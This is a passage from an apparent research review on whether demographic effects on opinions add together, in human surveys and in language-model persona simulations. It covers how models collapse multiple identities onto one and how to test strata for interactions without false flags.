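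Addition alone can produce this growth, so it doesn't contradict the finding that combinations have no surplus. Suppose three identities each shift answers by the same amount and in unrelated directions, like walking one kilometre north, then one east, then one straight up. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the start is 1, then 2, then 3. The observed figures, in the same units, are 1, 1.8 and 2.5. Real groups therefore grow more distinctive slightly more slowly than they would if unrelated shifts were added together, and no extra effect at the intersection is needed to explain the growth.

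An additive model should show the same growth. If the groups it simulates are no more distinctive when defined by three identities than by one, it has lost some of the main effects.

### Which people and questions the test covers

Black Republicans were probably absent from most of the human contests, because each stratum needed at least 100 respondents and a typical wave has about thirty Black Republicans. The evidence that people's answers add up therefore comes mainly from common combinations, such as White women or Protestant Republicans. Rare combinations might be additive too, but these contests provide little evidence that they are.

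The contest also covered only pairs of identities. The growth in distinctiveness from two identities to three is consistent with addition but isn't a direct test of it. Three attributes could produce an effect that no two of them produce, such as a difference found only among young Black men.

Pooling questions can also hide interactions. The panel asked about topics from automation to policing, and many questions have little to do with any particular intersection. A real interaction on a few questions about, say, abortion or discrimination would hardly affect an average over 15 waves. Closed questions limit what people can express, too. Two groups may choose the same option for different reasons, and accounts of intersectional experience often locate the difference in those reasons.

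Rennard and Xypolopoulos define addition in percentages, and they note that adding log-odds gives nearly the same predictions when shifts are small. But in 15 percent of the pairs, adding percentages predicted a share below zero for at least one option. Many of these cases are probably trivial, since fewer than 1 percent of respondents refuse to answer a question and even a small shift can make that share negative. The choice between percentages and log-odds still matters for opinions that almost everyone in a group holds or rejects.

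Finally, the data are in English, come from one country, and end in 2021. Rennard and Xypolopoulos say nobody has tested whether the result holds elsewhere. Boosted trees seldom predicted the European agreement scores much better than main effects did. That is consistent with the result, but the scores measure closeness to a model rather than people's answers.

### How raters judge the safety of chatbots

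A study of AI safety ratings seems to contradict the American results. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) reported strong intersectional effects on whether people consider a chatbot's replies safe, and concluded that race matters only in combination with other factors.

The data consist of 1,340 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. Between 60 and 104 raters, from a pool of 252 in the United States and India, judged the chatbot's last reply in each conversation. Each rater answered a long list of questions about possible harms, and the researchers counted the rater as calling the reply unsafe if they marked it unsafe on any question. In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully said it would wait. Seventy percent of Black raters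 called this unsafe, compared with 36 percent of White raters.

Homan and colleagues analysed about 101,000 ratings with Bayesian multilevel models. The models gave each rater and each conversation its own baseline, because some raters are stricter than others overall and some conversations shock most people. They estimated a separate coefficient for race combined with each of the other factors, such as gender, age and education, but did not treat strata as a level of their own, as MAIHDA does.

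The table shows four of the interactions the study emphasizes. An odds ratio above 1 means the combination makes people more likely to call a reply unsafe than the separate effects predict. The last column is the estimated probability that the effect is in the stated direction.

| Interaction | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Probability of direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian and woman | 0.47 | 0.23–0.93 | 99% |
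| South Asian and woman | 1.56 | 0.87–2.83 | 94% |
| Indigenous and more harmful content | 1.25 | 1.03–1.53 | 99% |
| Indigenous and no college education | 3.12 | 0.79–15.71 | 94% |

The bottom two rows come from a model of the 656 conversations that experts had graded for harm. In that model, an Indigenous woman's chance of calling a reply unsafe rises 33 points, from 20 percent for benign content to 53 percent for extreme content, while a White woman's rises 11 points. But the study had just ten Indigenous raters. The interval for education runs from a moderate negative effect to a nearly sixteenfold positive one, so the size of the effect is almost unknown.

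The result for East Asian women is firmer, though Homan and colleagues overstate it slightly. They report that East Asian women are 53.5 percent less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, but this figure reflects only the interaction (1 − 0.465). The comparison must also include the coefficients for being East Asian (0.874) and for being a woman (1.274). Multiplying all three gives 0.52, or 48 percent lower odds. Even this is approximate, because they describe their models as probit, and probit coefficients don't convert exactly into odds ratios, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on that conversion.

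The model of all the data has 35 interactions of race with gender, age or education, and only the one for East Asian women has a 95 percent interval that excludes an effect of zero. Even if none of the 35 were real, we would expect one or two to pass that test by chance. The same interaction appears in the model of graded conversations, but the two models share many raters, so this isn't an independent replication.

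The evidence looks stronger for interactions between race and the phase of data collection, where six of 14 intervals exclude the possibility of no effect. South Asian raters became much more likely than White raters to call content unsafe in the third phase, which contained more harmful conversations. Homan and colleagues suggest that raters of colour may be more sensitive to harm. However, the first two phases included raters in both India and the United States, while the third included only raters in the United States. The apparent sensitivity of South Asian raters could therefore reflect a difference between people living in India and people living in the United States. Black and Latine raters also shifted relative to White raters between the first and second phases. Those phases used the same conversations, so the shifts probably came from differences between the people recruited for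 each phase.

The claim that race matters only at intersections comes largely from what the race coefficients measure in a model with interactions. Each coefficient compares men of one race with White men in the first phase of the study, and several show almost no difference. In the model with only main effects, race has clear effects averaged over all raters. The odds of a less safe rating were 3.1 times as high for South Asian raters as for White raters, 2.3 times as high for Indigenous raters and about half as high for East Asian raters. All three intervals exclude equal odds.

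Adding the interactions raised the share of variance that demographics and phase explain from 28.1 to 29.7 percent, and Homan and colleagues say that the two kinds of model predict about equally well. The study therefore fits the American survey results better than its headline suggests. Main effects account for most of the explained variance, with some evidence of an exception for East Asian women. Testing that exception would take many more East Asian raters than the 24 in this study. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) is better suited to such questions because it recruited a large pool of raters with intersecting demographics to judge AI-generated images.

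### Trust in the police in England

*Intersectional inequalities in trust in the police in England* (Tura, Pickering and colleagues, 2025) applied MAIHDA to an attitude outside the United States. Between July 2022 and February 2024, the polling company YouGov asked 11,609 people to rate their trust in the police from 1 to 7. The study divided them into 96 strata by sex, ethnicity (White or non-White), age (three bands), social grade (four grades) and whether they lived in London.

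The VPC was 2.5 percent and the PCV was 59 percent, so interactions accounted for 41 percent of the differences between strata, a much larger share than in most MAIHDA studies. But strata differed so little in this survey that interactions accounted for only about 1 percent of the differences between individuals. A typical interaction was about 0.16 points on the seven-point scale.

Tura and colleagues found three strata whose intervals excluded zero. Two were White men aged 25 to 49 outside London, one in skilled manual work and the other in the lowest social grade. Both trusted the police almost 0.3 points less than their main effects predict. The third was White women aged 50 or over in the lowest grade outside London, who trusted the police 0.22 points more than predicted.

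All three strata consist of White people and have more than 230 members. Shrinkage would produce this pattern even if interactions were equally common in every group. With the variances in this study, a stratum needs nearly 100 people to keep half its raw interaction, and only 20 of the 96 have that many. The stratum with the lowest predicted trust, young non-White women in London in the lowest social grade, had seven members and would keep about 7 percent of its raw interaction.

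In Tura and colleagues' model, main effects alone predict a trust score of 3.32 for these young women, and the final estimate is 3.25. Their low trust therefore seems to be almost entirely a sum of separate effects, though the estimate is based on only seven people. Tura and colleagues suggest instead that low trust in such groups reflects a compounding of disadvantages.

Some of the study's large interaction share may come from treating all non-White people as one group. Lam, Koay and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of grouping ethnicities more coarsely in *Intersectional relationships between age, sex, ethnicity, nationality and experience of racism*. They analysed whether 14,043 people in the United Kingdom reported ever experiencing racism, which is an experience rather than an attitude. With 21 ethnic categories, the PCV was 92.8 percent. When they merged the same people into five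 categories, the PCV fell to 77.0 percent, so the interaction share rose from 7 to 23 percent. The VPC stayed at about 26 percent.

The likely cause is that the make-up of a broad category varies with another attribute, as in the earlier example of Indian and Vietnamese respondents. Lam and colleagues' "White" category combines White British people with Eastern Europeans and Gypsies and Travellers, who report far more racism. White people without British nationality are unlikely to be White British.

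An auditor could easily make the same mistake by comparing a model's answers for "Black British Caribbean women" with human results for all non-White women. The human benchmark should use the same questions and demographic categories as the persona prompts. If that leaves too few people to estimate an interaction, the additive prediction is a reasonable default, but the auditor can't claim that no interaction exists in the real group.

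## Whether a model told two identities uses both

When real Americans share two common identities, their answers come close to the sum of two shifts, one for each identity. A model that simulates a Black Republican should therefore shift its answers for both identities. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested this on eight models, ranging from open ones with 7 to 9 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The models produced 21 million simulated answer distributions for people with one, two or three stated identities. The researchers compared these with the real groups' answers in the American Trends Panel and concluded that a model given two identities mostly uses one and ignores the other.

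### Errors as tracers

A model's answer for Black Republicans doesn't by itself show which parts of the prompt the model used. If the answer resembles the one for Black people in general, the model may have ignored party, or party may matter little on that question. Rennard and Xypolopoulos therefore track the model's mistakes.

They calculate the model's error for each identity by subtracting the real distribution of answers from the simulated one. For example, the model might put too many Black respondents in one category. They then calculate the error for the pair of identities. If the model used both, its error for the pair should resemble the sum of the two separate errors. If it used only race and ignored party, its error for the pair should resemble its error for Black people.

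The errors below are invented. They are in percentage points, for a question with three possible answers.

| | A lot | A little | Not at all | Similarity to the pair's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error for Black people | +10 | −10 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Error for Republicans | 0 | −10 | +10 | 0.41 |
| Sum of the two errors | +10 | −20 | +10 | 0.81 |
| Error for Black Republicans | +9 | −8 | −1 | – |

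The last column is the cosine similarity, the same measure of direction as in the human contest. The pair's error is closer to the error for Black people than to the sum, so this question counts as a collapse onto race. For GPT-4o-mini, the study's reference model, the pair's error was closer to the error for a single identity than to the sum in 78.4 percent of about 336,000 such contests.

The tracer works only because real people's answers are nearly additive. If Black Republicans had strong views that neither Black people nor Republicans as a whole shared, a model that added the two effects perfectly would still make a new error on the pair, and that error might not resemble any of the candidate errors.

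### Putting 78.4 percent on a scale

Noise decides many close cases, as it does in the human contest, so a perfectly additive model would score above 0 percent and a fully collapsed one below 100. No formula gives the chance level, so Rennard and Xypolopoulos measured it on artificial pairs.

They built one set of artificial errors by adding GPT-4o-mini's real errors for two identities, and another by copying the larger of the two. To make both sets realistic, they ran the model four times on the same survey wave, recorded how much its answers changed between runs, and added changes of that size. (A difference between two runs contains the noise of both, so they divided it by the square root of 2.) A single identity won 40.3 percent of contests when the truth was exactly additive and 84.3 percent when it was complete collapse. The *collapse index* places the real score between these endpoints:

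collapse index = (78.4 − 40.3) ÷ (84.3 − 40.3) = 38.1 ÷ 44.0 = 0.87

An index of 0 means perfect addition and 1 means complete collapse. Halving the noise estimate hardly changes GPT-4o-mini's index, but doubling it lowers the index to 0.74.

The contest compares only directions, so it can't distinguish a model that ignores party from one that gives party a very small weight. An index of 0.87 therefore doesn't mean that the model drops an identity 87 percent of the time. It is evidence against the model reducing both identities' weights equally. If a model gave each identity half its proper weight, the pair's error would still point along the sum, and the sum would usually win.

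### Results for two and three identities

The table gives each model's score for pairs, its index based on its own noise, and how often the full sum won when the prompt contained three identities.

| Model | Pairs best explained by one identity | Collapse index | Three identities: full sum wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (two waves) | 79.1% | 0.90 | 8.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (two waves) | 77.8% | 0.83 | 8.6% |
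| GPT-4o | 77.6% | 0.86 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.9% | 0.85 | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.4% | 0.86 | 7.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 81.2% | 0.90 | 8.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 75.3% | 0.84 | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | 0.95 | 10.0% |

The newest two models collapse about as often as the others, but the evidence on them is thinner because they answered only two of the 15 waves, one about local crime and personal worries and the other about science. Nobody appears to have repeated the contest on later models, so Rennard and Xypolopoulos go too far when they call the limitation structural and suggest that the next release won't remove it.

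With three identities, the model's error is compared with the sum of the three single-identity errors, each of those errors alone, and the measured error for each pair. The sum would be the best match in 67.2 percent of cases for a perfectly additive model and 6.6 percent for a fully collapsed one, so the observed 8 to 10 percent is close to complete collapse. One of the pairs was the best match in 52 to 66 percent of cases, and a single identity in about a third. The high share for pairs doesn't show that models combine two identities, because a model's answer for a pair already mostly reflects one of them.

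A separate check compares GPT-4o-mini's shift for a pair of identities with its shifts for each identity alone, all measured from its answer for an average American. The sum of the two single-identity shifts was the closest match in 9.3 percent of comparisons, against 29.7 percent for a perfectly additive model with the same amount of noise. Because this check uses no survey data, errors in the human figures can't explain the gap.

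Changing how the models were asked made little difference. A single identity still won between 75.3 and 83.4 percent of contests when models answered as one person at a time or when the researchers read the answer probabilities directly. Only two models were tested with instructions to integrate both identities or reason step by step. On the waves tested, GPT-4o-mini's score went from 79.4 to 79.5 percent when it was told to integrate both identities, and to 79.0 when it was asked to reason step by step. Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse, rising from 79.7 percent to 83.1 with the instruction to integrate and 85.5 with step-by-step reasoning. Reversing the order of the identities didn't change which one won in 76 percent of cases for Gemma and 88 percent for Haiku, so position in the prompt isn't the main cause.

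### Which identity survives

For each collapsed pair, Rennard and Xypolopoulos checked whether the identity the model kept was the one that affects real people's answers more. It was in 53 to 58 percent of cases, compared with the 50 to 52 percent expected by chance. A simulated Black Republican may therefore answer one question as a Black person and the next as a Republican, largely regardless of which identity matters more for the question.

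Models kept race 9.5 percentage points less often than its influence on real answers warranted and religion 5.0 points less often, but they kept gender 12.5 points too often. They kept race too rarely on all 15 topics, including the wave about racial issues. GPT-4o-mini kept Black, Hispanic, Asian, mixed-race, atheist and Jewish identities 19 to 23 points too rarely, and "White" about 16 points too often.

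The researchers describe this as discarding minority identities, but a less selective process could produce much of the same pattern. Models keep most attributes in 43 to 53 percent of contests, regardless of the competing attribute, while the human figures range from 22 to 78 percent. A model that chose at random would also keep influential identities too rarely and unimportant ones too often. It would keep "White" far too often, because White Americans are the majority and differ little from the population average. Small groups may also look more distinctive than they are, because the researchers do not mention correcting for noise in the distances they use to determine which identity matters more.

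Which identity dominates depends partly on its type, though, and not only on chance. In a comparison that used only simulated answers, race dominated the other identity in 39 percent of pairs and religion in 35 percent, compared with 63 percent for age. When race was paired with party, party dominated 73 percent of the time, so a simulated Black Republican usually answers more like a simulated Republican than a simulated Black person.

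Safety training could explain the neglect of race and religion, since developers train models to be careful about both. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested this with the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained only on raw text. It already kept race 10.8 points too rarely and religion 5.3 points too rarely. Later training changed these figures by no more than 0.6 points, in a test that could have detected changes of 5.9 points for race and 2.7 for religion. Mistral-7B gave similar results on two waves. In these two models, the neglect therefore comes mostly from the initial training on text. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 can't be tested this way because their base versions are not public.

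The study does not show whether models fail to represent the second identity or represent it without using it. Robbani's results for Mistral-7B favour the second explanation, because the model's internal representations distinguished combined groups fairly well while its answers hardly depended on them.

### Error that every answer shares

Some of a model's error has nothing to do with identity. The models get the distribution wrong even when the prompt asks about an average American, and this population-level error is 0.8 to 1.0 times as large as the error for a pair. Every simulated answer contains it, so all of a model's errors look alike. Even the error for an unrelated identity, such as an age group when the pair is race and party, has a median similarity of 0.84 to the pair's error. The sum scores 0.94 and the better single identity 0.96. An auditor who didn't know that an unrelated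 identity scores 0.84 could easily take 0.94 as proof that a model adds identities correctly. After Rennard and Xypolopoulos subtracted the population-level error, the similarity of the unrelated identity fell to 0.28.

The shared error also distorts the contest, because adding two errors counts it twice. The correct prediction for an additive model subtracts it once:

error for the pair = error for A + error for B − error for the average American

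In the corrected contest, a single identity wins 73.6 percent of GPT-4o-mini's contests, and the endpoints move to 35.5 and 83.1 percent, which gives an index of 0.80. The index ranges from 0.80 to 0.95 across all eight models, so the main conclusion still holds. The corrected contest is fairer, and its result should arguably have been the headline.

The shared error is a bigger problem for another of the study's measures. Rennard and Xypolopoulos fitted a weight for each single identity to estimate how much of it remains in the pair, as they had done for people. The median sum of the two weights was 1.83 for people and between 0.91 and 1.03 for the models. The researchers describe the models' total as an "identity budget" of one. But the human weights apply to shifts from the population, while the models' weights apply to errors that all contain the same population-level error.

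Suppose a model adds identities perfectly, its shared error is nine-tenths the size of its error for the pair, and the parts specific to each identity are equal in size and unrelated in direction. The best-fitting weights would total only about 1.06, because weights totaling about 1 reproduce the shared part. Most of the contrast between 1.83 and 1 is therefore not evidence of collapse. Better evidence comes from about 26,000 contests in which GPT-4o-mini's two single errors had little in common. On the same assumptions, a perfectly additive model's weights would total at least 1.5 in those contests, but the median total was 1.02.

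### Memorised tables and unusual personas

The panel's results for single groups are public, but those for combined groups are not. A model that had memorised the published figures might answer for Black Republicans by repeating the nearest single-group figure, which would look exactly like collapse.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos reply that the models' answers for single identities are too inaccurate to be copies of the survey figures. Their errors are 1.8 to about 4 times the *sampling-noise floor*, the error that even a perfect simulator would show because the survey figures come from a finite sample. Errors this large rule out exact recall but not a vague memory of the tables. A more direct test divides GPT-4o-mini's contests into thirds by the accuracy of its single-identity answers. If memory caused collapse, the most accurate third should collapse most. The collapse rates were nearly equal,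 at 78.5, 78.0 and 78.7 percent, so memory is an unlikely explanation.

With sampling noise removed, errors across all profiles are, if anything, slightly lower for unusual combinations of identities. The raw errors, however, seem to support a claim from earlier research that models do worst on personas who go against type. For example, GPT-4o-mini's average error for Republican atheists is high, at 0.277. But the survey includes few Republican atheists, and noise in their real answers accounts for about 0.099 of that error. The remaining 0.178 is below the average for typical personas.

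That slight advantage may not be real. The correction subtracts too much when a model's true error is larger than the noise, and it subtracts most from the smallest groups. Groups of at least 100 people need no correction and also show no penalty, but this threshold excludes many of the rarest combinations, probably including Black Republicans in a typical wave. The results show that uncorrected audits exaggerate the penalty for unusual personas, but they don't establish that the penalty is zero.

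Accuracy may still differ between groups for other reasons. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites a study in Singapore in which simulations were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas and much less accurate for Malay people aged 35 to 44. A national survey would include few people in the last group, so sampling noise may explain part of the gap.

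### Wrong identities and missing identities

A simulated Black Republican can be inaccurate because the model misrepresents Black people or Republicans, or because it uses only one of the two identities. To separate these failures, Rennard and Xypolopoulos compared three ways of estimating the answers of people with a given pair of identities. The table shows the average total variation distance between each estimate and the real answers.

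| Estimate of the pair's answers | GPT-4o-mini | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer for the pair | 0.238 | 0.296 | 0.345 |
| Sum of the model's single-identity answers | 0.247 | 0.322 | 0.358 |
| Sum of the real single-identity answers | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.061 |

Adding the model's own single-identity answers makes the estimate slightly worse, so forcing current models to add would not make them accurate. Adding real respondents' single-identity answers instead reduces GPT-4o-mini's error by about three-quarters. This comparison favors the real answers because the same respondents supply both the prediction and the answers it is tested against, but adding real answers also worked well when these came from separate halves of the sample. Most of the inaccuracy therefore comes from the model's wrong answers for single identities.

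GPT-4o-mini makes party the strongest influence on 12 of 15 topics, but among real people, party is strongest only on political topics. The model roughly doubles the effects of gender and party. On the question about paying bills, it shifts high earners' answers in the right direction but 2.5 times too far. On a question about job worries, it gives Hispanic people exactly the same answers as the average American, although the real distributions differ by 0.23. It puts 5.1 percent of people in the "refused" category, compared with 0.7 percent in the survey.

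Some of the measured error may come from changes in opinion since the survey, which dates from 2017 to 2021, because the prompts don't mention a year. This affects the accuracy figures much more than the contests, which mainly compare a model's answers with one another.

Leaving out an identity reduces accuracy less because most identities shift answers only a little. If a model predicted single groups perfectly but used only one of two identities, its error would typically be about the size of the missing shift, which averages between 0.04 and 0.09, well below GPT-4o-mini's current error of 0.238. The error would be larger on questions where the missing identity shifts answers a lot.

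Greater accuracy doesn't seem to make a model collapse less often. GPT-5.5's errors were 34 to 38 percent lower than GPT-4o-mini's on the same questions, yet it collapsed about as often. As models get better at single identities, collapse will account for a larger share of the remaining error. Developers can try to train models to combine identities, but researchers who already have survey data don't need to wait. Rennard and Xypolopoulos recommend comparing simulations with multilevel regression and poststratification, a standard statistical method that estimates small groups' opinions using information from larger ones.

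### Longer profiles

If models could use only one or two identities, most details in a long profile would have no effect. The best evidence against this limit comes from Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026). They gave 37 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, the profiles of 100 real Lithuanian employees and asked the models to complete a 68-item questionnaire about work. Each profile had 11 fields, such as age, education, managerial role and sector. The researchers then changed one field and kept the others the same.

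| Changed field | Average shift in simulated answers | Average difference between real groups |
|---|---|---|
| Managerial role | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Gender | 0.06 | None detected |

The figures are in human standard deviations. Every model responded to both role and education, almost always in the same direction as the human difference. A model that used only one field for everyone could not respond to both. The average effect of role was also at least as large as the human difference, and it would probably have been smaller if a model had used role for some people and education for others.

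The two studies don't contradict each other outright. The Lithuanian profiles contained no race, religion or party, and role has an obvious connection to questions about work. The human estimate for education is also weak because only 15 respondents had stopped at secondary education. Most importantly, changing one field at a time doesn't test whether the effects add. A test of that would change role and education together and check whether the shift equals the sum of the separate shifts.

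Adding fields to the profiles didn't steadily improve the simulations either. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė combined several measures of similarity to the human data into a score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.67 when profiles included only gender and age, 0.61 when they also included role and education, and 0.70 with the full profile.

*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar effect inside the models. It started with personas defined by age and gender, then added details such as education and decision style. In a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, the average distance between the personas' internal representations fell from 14.38 to 5.90, although more detail should have increased it. That is a drop of 59 percent, compared with about 35 percent in the base version, before further training. Later training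 hardly mattered in the Llama result, but that result concerned which identity survived rather than the distance between personas.

The same study reports that models often fail to separate groups that disagree strongly in real life. Across opinions, moral dilemmas and website preferences, the correlations between human and simulated disagreement ranged from weakly positive to negative. This result is hard to interpret because the study defined groups by up to four attributes and selected the pairs that disagreed most, which favours small groups with noisy averages. Even a good simulator would then show a weaker correlation. The study also found that short age-and-gender personas predicted responses to marketing better than detailed customer profiles did. That finding is also hard to interpret, because the profiles differed in content as well as length.

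The choice of attributes in a prompt may matter more than their number. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) built personas from five attributes chosen separately for each survey question, and tested six open models on four surveys from the United States and Germany. Choosing the attributes that correlated most strongly with people's answers in the survey data worked better than letting the model choose. The personas also worked better on questions that divided people than on questions on which they nearly agreed, while prompts without a persona showed the opposite pattern.

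This is useful advice for anyone with survey data, especially if a model will neglect some of the attributes, but it isn't evidence that the models combined all five. The attributes could be attitudes as well as demographics, so the models may have relied mostly on a single closely related opinion. Fröhling and colleagues also compared answers for the whole population, where errors for different strata can cancel out.

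### Effects that change in combination

An additive prediction assumes that an attribute has the same effect alone as it has on average in combination with others. Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption for how models treat users in *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* They told four models a user's age, gender and culture, separately or together, and measured the models' responses to 300 accounts of emotional experiences. One score, from 0 to 2, measured how far a reply explored feelings that the user had not mentioned. When age was the only attribute given, telling LLaMA-3-70B that the user was 55 or over lowered its score by 0.667. Averaged over combinations with gender and culture, the effect was only 0.003.

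Some effects changed direction. The same model attributed slightly less anger to men when gender was the only attribute (−0.005) and slightly more when it was combined with others (+0.003). Those effects are too small to mean much, but the near disappearance of the age effect is harder to dismiss. It resembles the problem with Sainath's labels, where a model's response to "men" differed from its average response to men of four races. Collapse could shrink an effect this way, but the study didn't test which attribute the model used.

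The wording of the prompt can create a similar discrepancy. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of 57 attributes in open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the wording changed, remeasured effects gave better predictions than the old ones in all six models tested for this. An auditor who uses one template for single identities and another for pairs may therefore mistake a wording effect for an interaction. Rennard and Xypolopoulos avoided this by using the same template for both.

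### Whether one person's answers fit together

A model could match a group's answers to each question separately and still combine those answers in ways that no real respondent does. For instance, its simulated Black Republicans might answer some questions like typical Black Democrats and others like typical White Republicans.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared simulated and real respondents by their whole sets of answers. Six models answered 100 questions from each of two American surveys, with up to eight attributes in the prompt. For each real respondent, the researchers measured the distance to the simulated respondent with the most similar answers. They took the 95th percentile of these distances, which reflects the people the simulation covers worst, and divided it by the 95th percentile of the distances between each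 real respondent and the most similar other real respondent. A result of 1 means the simulation covers real people as well as another human sample would.

| Source of the simulated respondents | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Each answer drawn independently | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |

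The second row shows a deliberately crude method that draws each answer at random from the group's real distribution for that question and ignores all connections between questions. It still beat every model in the main test. A *Gaussian copula* also reproduces the correlations between pairs of questions. Both methods had an advantage because they used the real answers of the people they had to match. Some models did better with more reasoning or with their full history of earlier answers in the prompt, but none matched the copula under any setting tested.

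Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė avoided that advantage by fitting a copula to 163 employees and using it to simulate 100 others. The copula scored 0.82 on their similarity measure, about the same as the best language model (0.81), while the real answers of those 100 people scored 0.89. The language models' answers were also too consistent, with scales meant to measure different things overlapping too much in 67 percent of comparisons, compared with 33 percent among the real employees. A simple classifier could tell simulated employees from real ones almost perfectly.

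Collapse might contribute to these problems, but it can't be the only cause, because they also appear when a prompt contains only one identity. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Phi-3, one attribute at a time and examined how its average answers to different questions correlated across groups. These correlations matched the human pattern at 0.63, whereas two halves of the human sample matched each other almost perfectly. For correlations between broad topics, the match fell to 0.36.

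Better answers to individual questions would help only partly. When Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the models' answers to match the real distribution for every question, the scores improved to 1.13–1.15 on the World Values Survey and 1.18–1.23 on the election survey. These scores were better than those from drawing each answer independently, but still worse than the copula's.

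## Testing hundreds of combinations without false alarms

Contests that pool hundreds of thousands of comparisons show how a model usually combines identities, but many auditors want to know which specific strata a model treats in ways its main effects don't predict. Six attributes can produce hundreds of two-attribute strata, so a careless test will flag many by mistake. Rahul and colleagues showed that a widely used test does this even when the effects of identities simply add together. They developed a stricter test and used it to audit what language models assume about invented Indian people.

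### A rule that addition already satisfies

Many audits call a bias intersectional if a stratum lies further from the average than either of its identities does alone. In the earlier example of Muslim women, one identity shifts anxiety by 3 points and the other shifts depression by 4. Together these shifts put the stratum √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the average, so the rule would flag it even without an interaction.

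Rahul and colleagues prove how general the problem is. When two shifts add, the combined distance is greater than the longer shift whenever

cosine of the angle between them > −(shorter shift ÷ twice the longer shift)

For shifts of equal length, this means any angle below 120 degrees. At 120 degrees, the shifts and their sum form an equilateral triangle, so all three have the same length. For shifts of 3 and 4 points, the limit is about 112 degrees, and for very unequal shifts it approaches 90. Two shifts at right angles therefore always pass, and unrelated shifts across many questions tend to be nearly at right angles. If the audit measures only one outcome, any two penalties pass, because their sum is larger than either.

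Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) drew this kind of conclusion in *Compounding Disadvantage*, an audit of how models treat different students. They described students to four models and measured the reading level of the models' explanations of mathematics and science problems. Explanations for the most privileged and most marginalized profiles differed by up to 2.55 grade levels. They concluded that effects "compound non-additively" because the combined gaps were larger than any single attribute predicts.

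The separate effects of income and college, added together, seem to explain much of the combined gap that Gupta and colleagues reported. High-income students at the elite Indian Institutes of Technology received explanations 0.47 standard deviations more complex than those for low-income students at state colleges. For GPT-4o-mini on Indian entrance-exam problems, the separate gaps were 0.21 for income and 0.17 for college, which add up to 0.38. The other 0.09 could be an interaction, noise or a difference between the sets of profiles. They also found that reading levels varied more as they added attributes to the profiles, but independent effects that add together would produce that too.

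One of their results is closer to evidence of an interaction. Disability lowered the reading level by 1.06 grades for students from Scheduled Tribes and by 0.54 for those from Scheduled Castes (both official categories of disadvantaged groups in India). If the effects of caste and disability were additive, these penalties would be equal apart from noise. The study reports that the larger penalty differs significantly from zero, but showing an interaction requires testing whether it differs from the other penalties.

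### Measuring the distance from the additive prediction

Rahul and colleagues' alternative, ADDIS, uses a regression with only main effects to predict each persona's whole profile of answers. It subtracts the prediction from the persona's actual profile to get a residual for each question, then averages each question's residuals over everyone in a stratum to get the stratum's mean residual. If the regression predicts 3 points of anxiety and 4 of depression for Muslim women, and the language model gives them 3 and 6, the mean residual is (0, 2) and its length is 2.

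Small strata usually have the longest residuals because they are noisy, so the auditor needs to know what lengths to expect when identities don't interact. The auditor could estimate these by shuffling the personas' identities and recalculating, but this removes the main effects along with the interactions, so a stratum can look exceptional just because one of its identities matters.

Rahul and colleagues instead use a method based on work by David Freedman and David Lane. They keep each persona's predicted answers, randomly flip the signs of the persona's residuals, and add the two back together. Suppose 100 personas in a stratum have an average residual of +0.5 on some question, with a standard deviation of 1. After the random flips, the average will usually fall within about 0.1 of zero. This removes the interaction but keeps the main effects and the size of each persona's noise.

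They make 2,000 of these *null datasets*, refit the regression to each and recalculate all the lengths. They then express each stratum's observed length as a number of standard deviations above what is typical for that stratum in the null datasets. This puts large and small strata on the same scale.

The audit covered 738 strata, and testing each at the usual 5 percent level would produce about 37 false flags even if there were no interactions. To limit these, Rahul and colleagues find the highest standardized score in each null dataset and flag a real stratum only if its score exceeds 95 percent of these maxima. The chance of even one false flag among all 738 strata should be at most 5 percent.

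### False flags and missed interactions

Nobody knows which strata really interact in a language model's answers, so real data can't show which test is right. Rahul and colleagues therefore built 150 artificial datasets from the answers of three small models. They computed each persona's answer by adding the average answer, the shifts for its six attribute values, and its own leftover noise with a random sign. These data contain realistic main effects and no interactions. The researchers then added interactions of known size to measure how many each test finds.

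| Test | Datasets with a false flag | False flags per dataset | Planted interactions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-attribute rule, identities shuffled | 100% | 66.1 | 48% |
| Single-attribute rule, main effects kept | 2.7% | 0.03 | 32% |
| ADDIS | 8.7% | 0.09 | 84% |

When the null datasets were made by shuffling identities, only 6 percent of the strata that the single-attribute rule flagged had a planted interaction. Keeping the main effects in the null datasets nearly eliminates the false flags, but the rule still misses two-thirds of the interactions because it measures distance from the average. Suppose the main effects alone place a stratum 5 points from the average. An interaction of 1 point in the same direction moves it to 6 points, but an interaction of 1 point at a right angle moves it only to √26, or about 5.1, which is hard to distinguish from noise. For planted interactions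 of 0.8 standard deviations, the rule with main effects kept found 93 percent of those in the same direction and 35 percent of those at a right angle. ADDIS found 90 percent and 97 percent, respectively.

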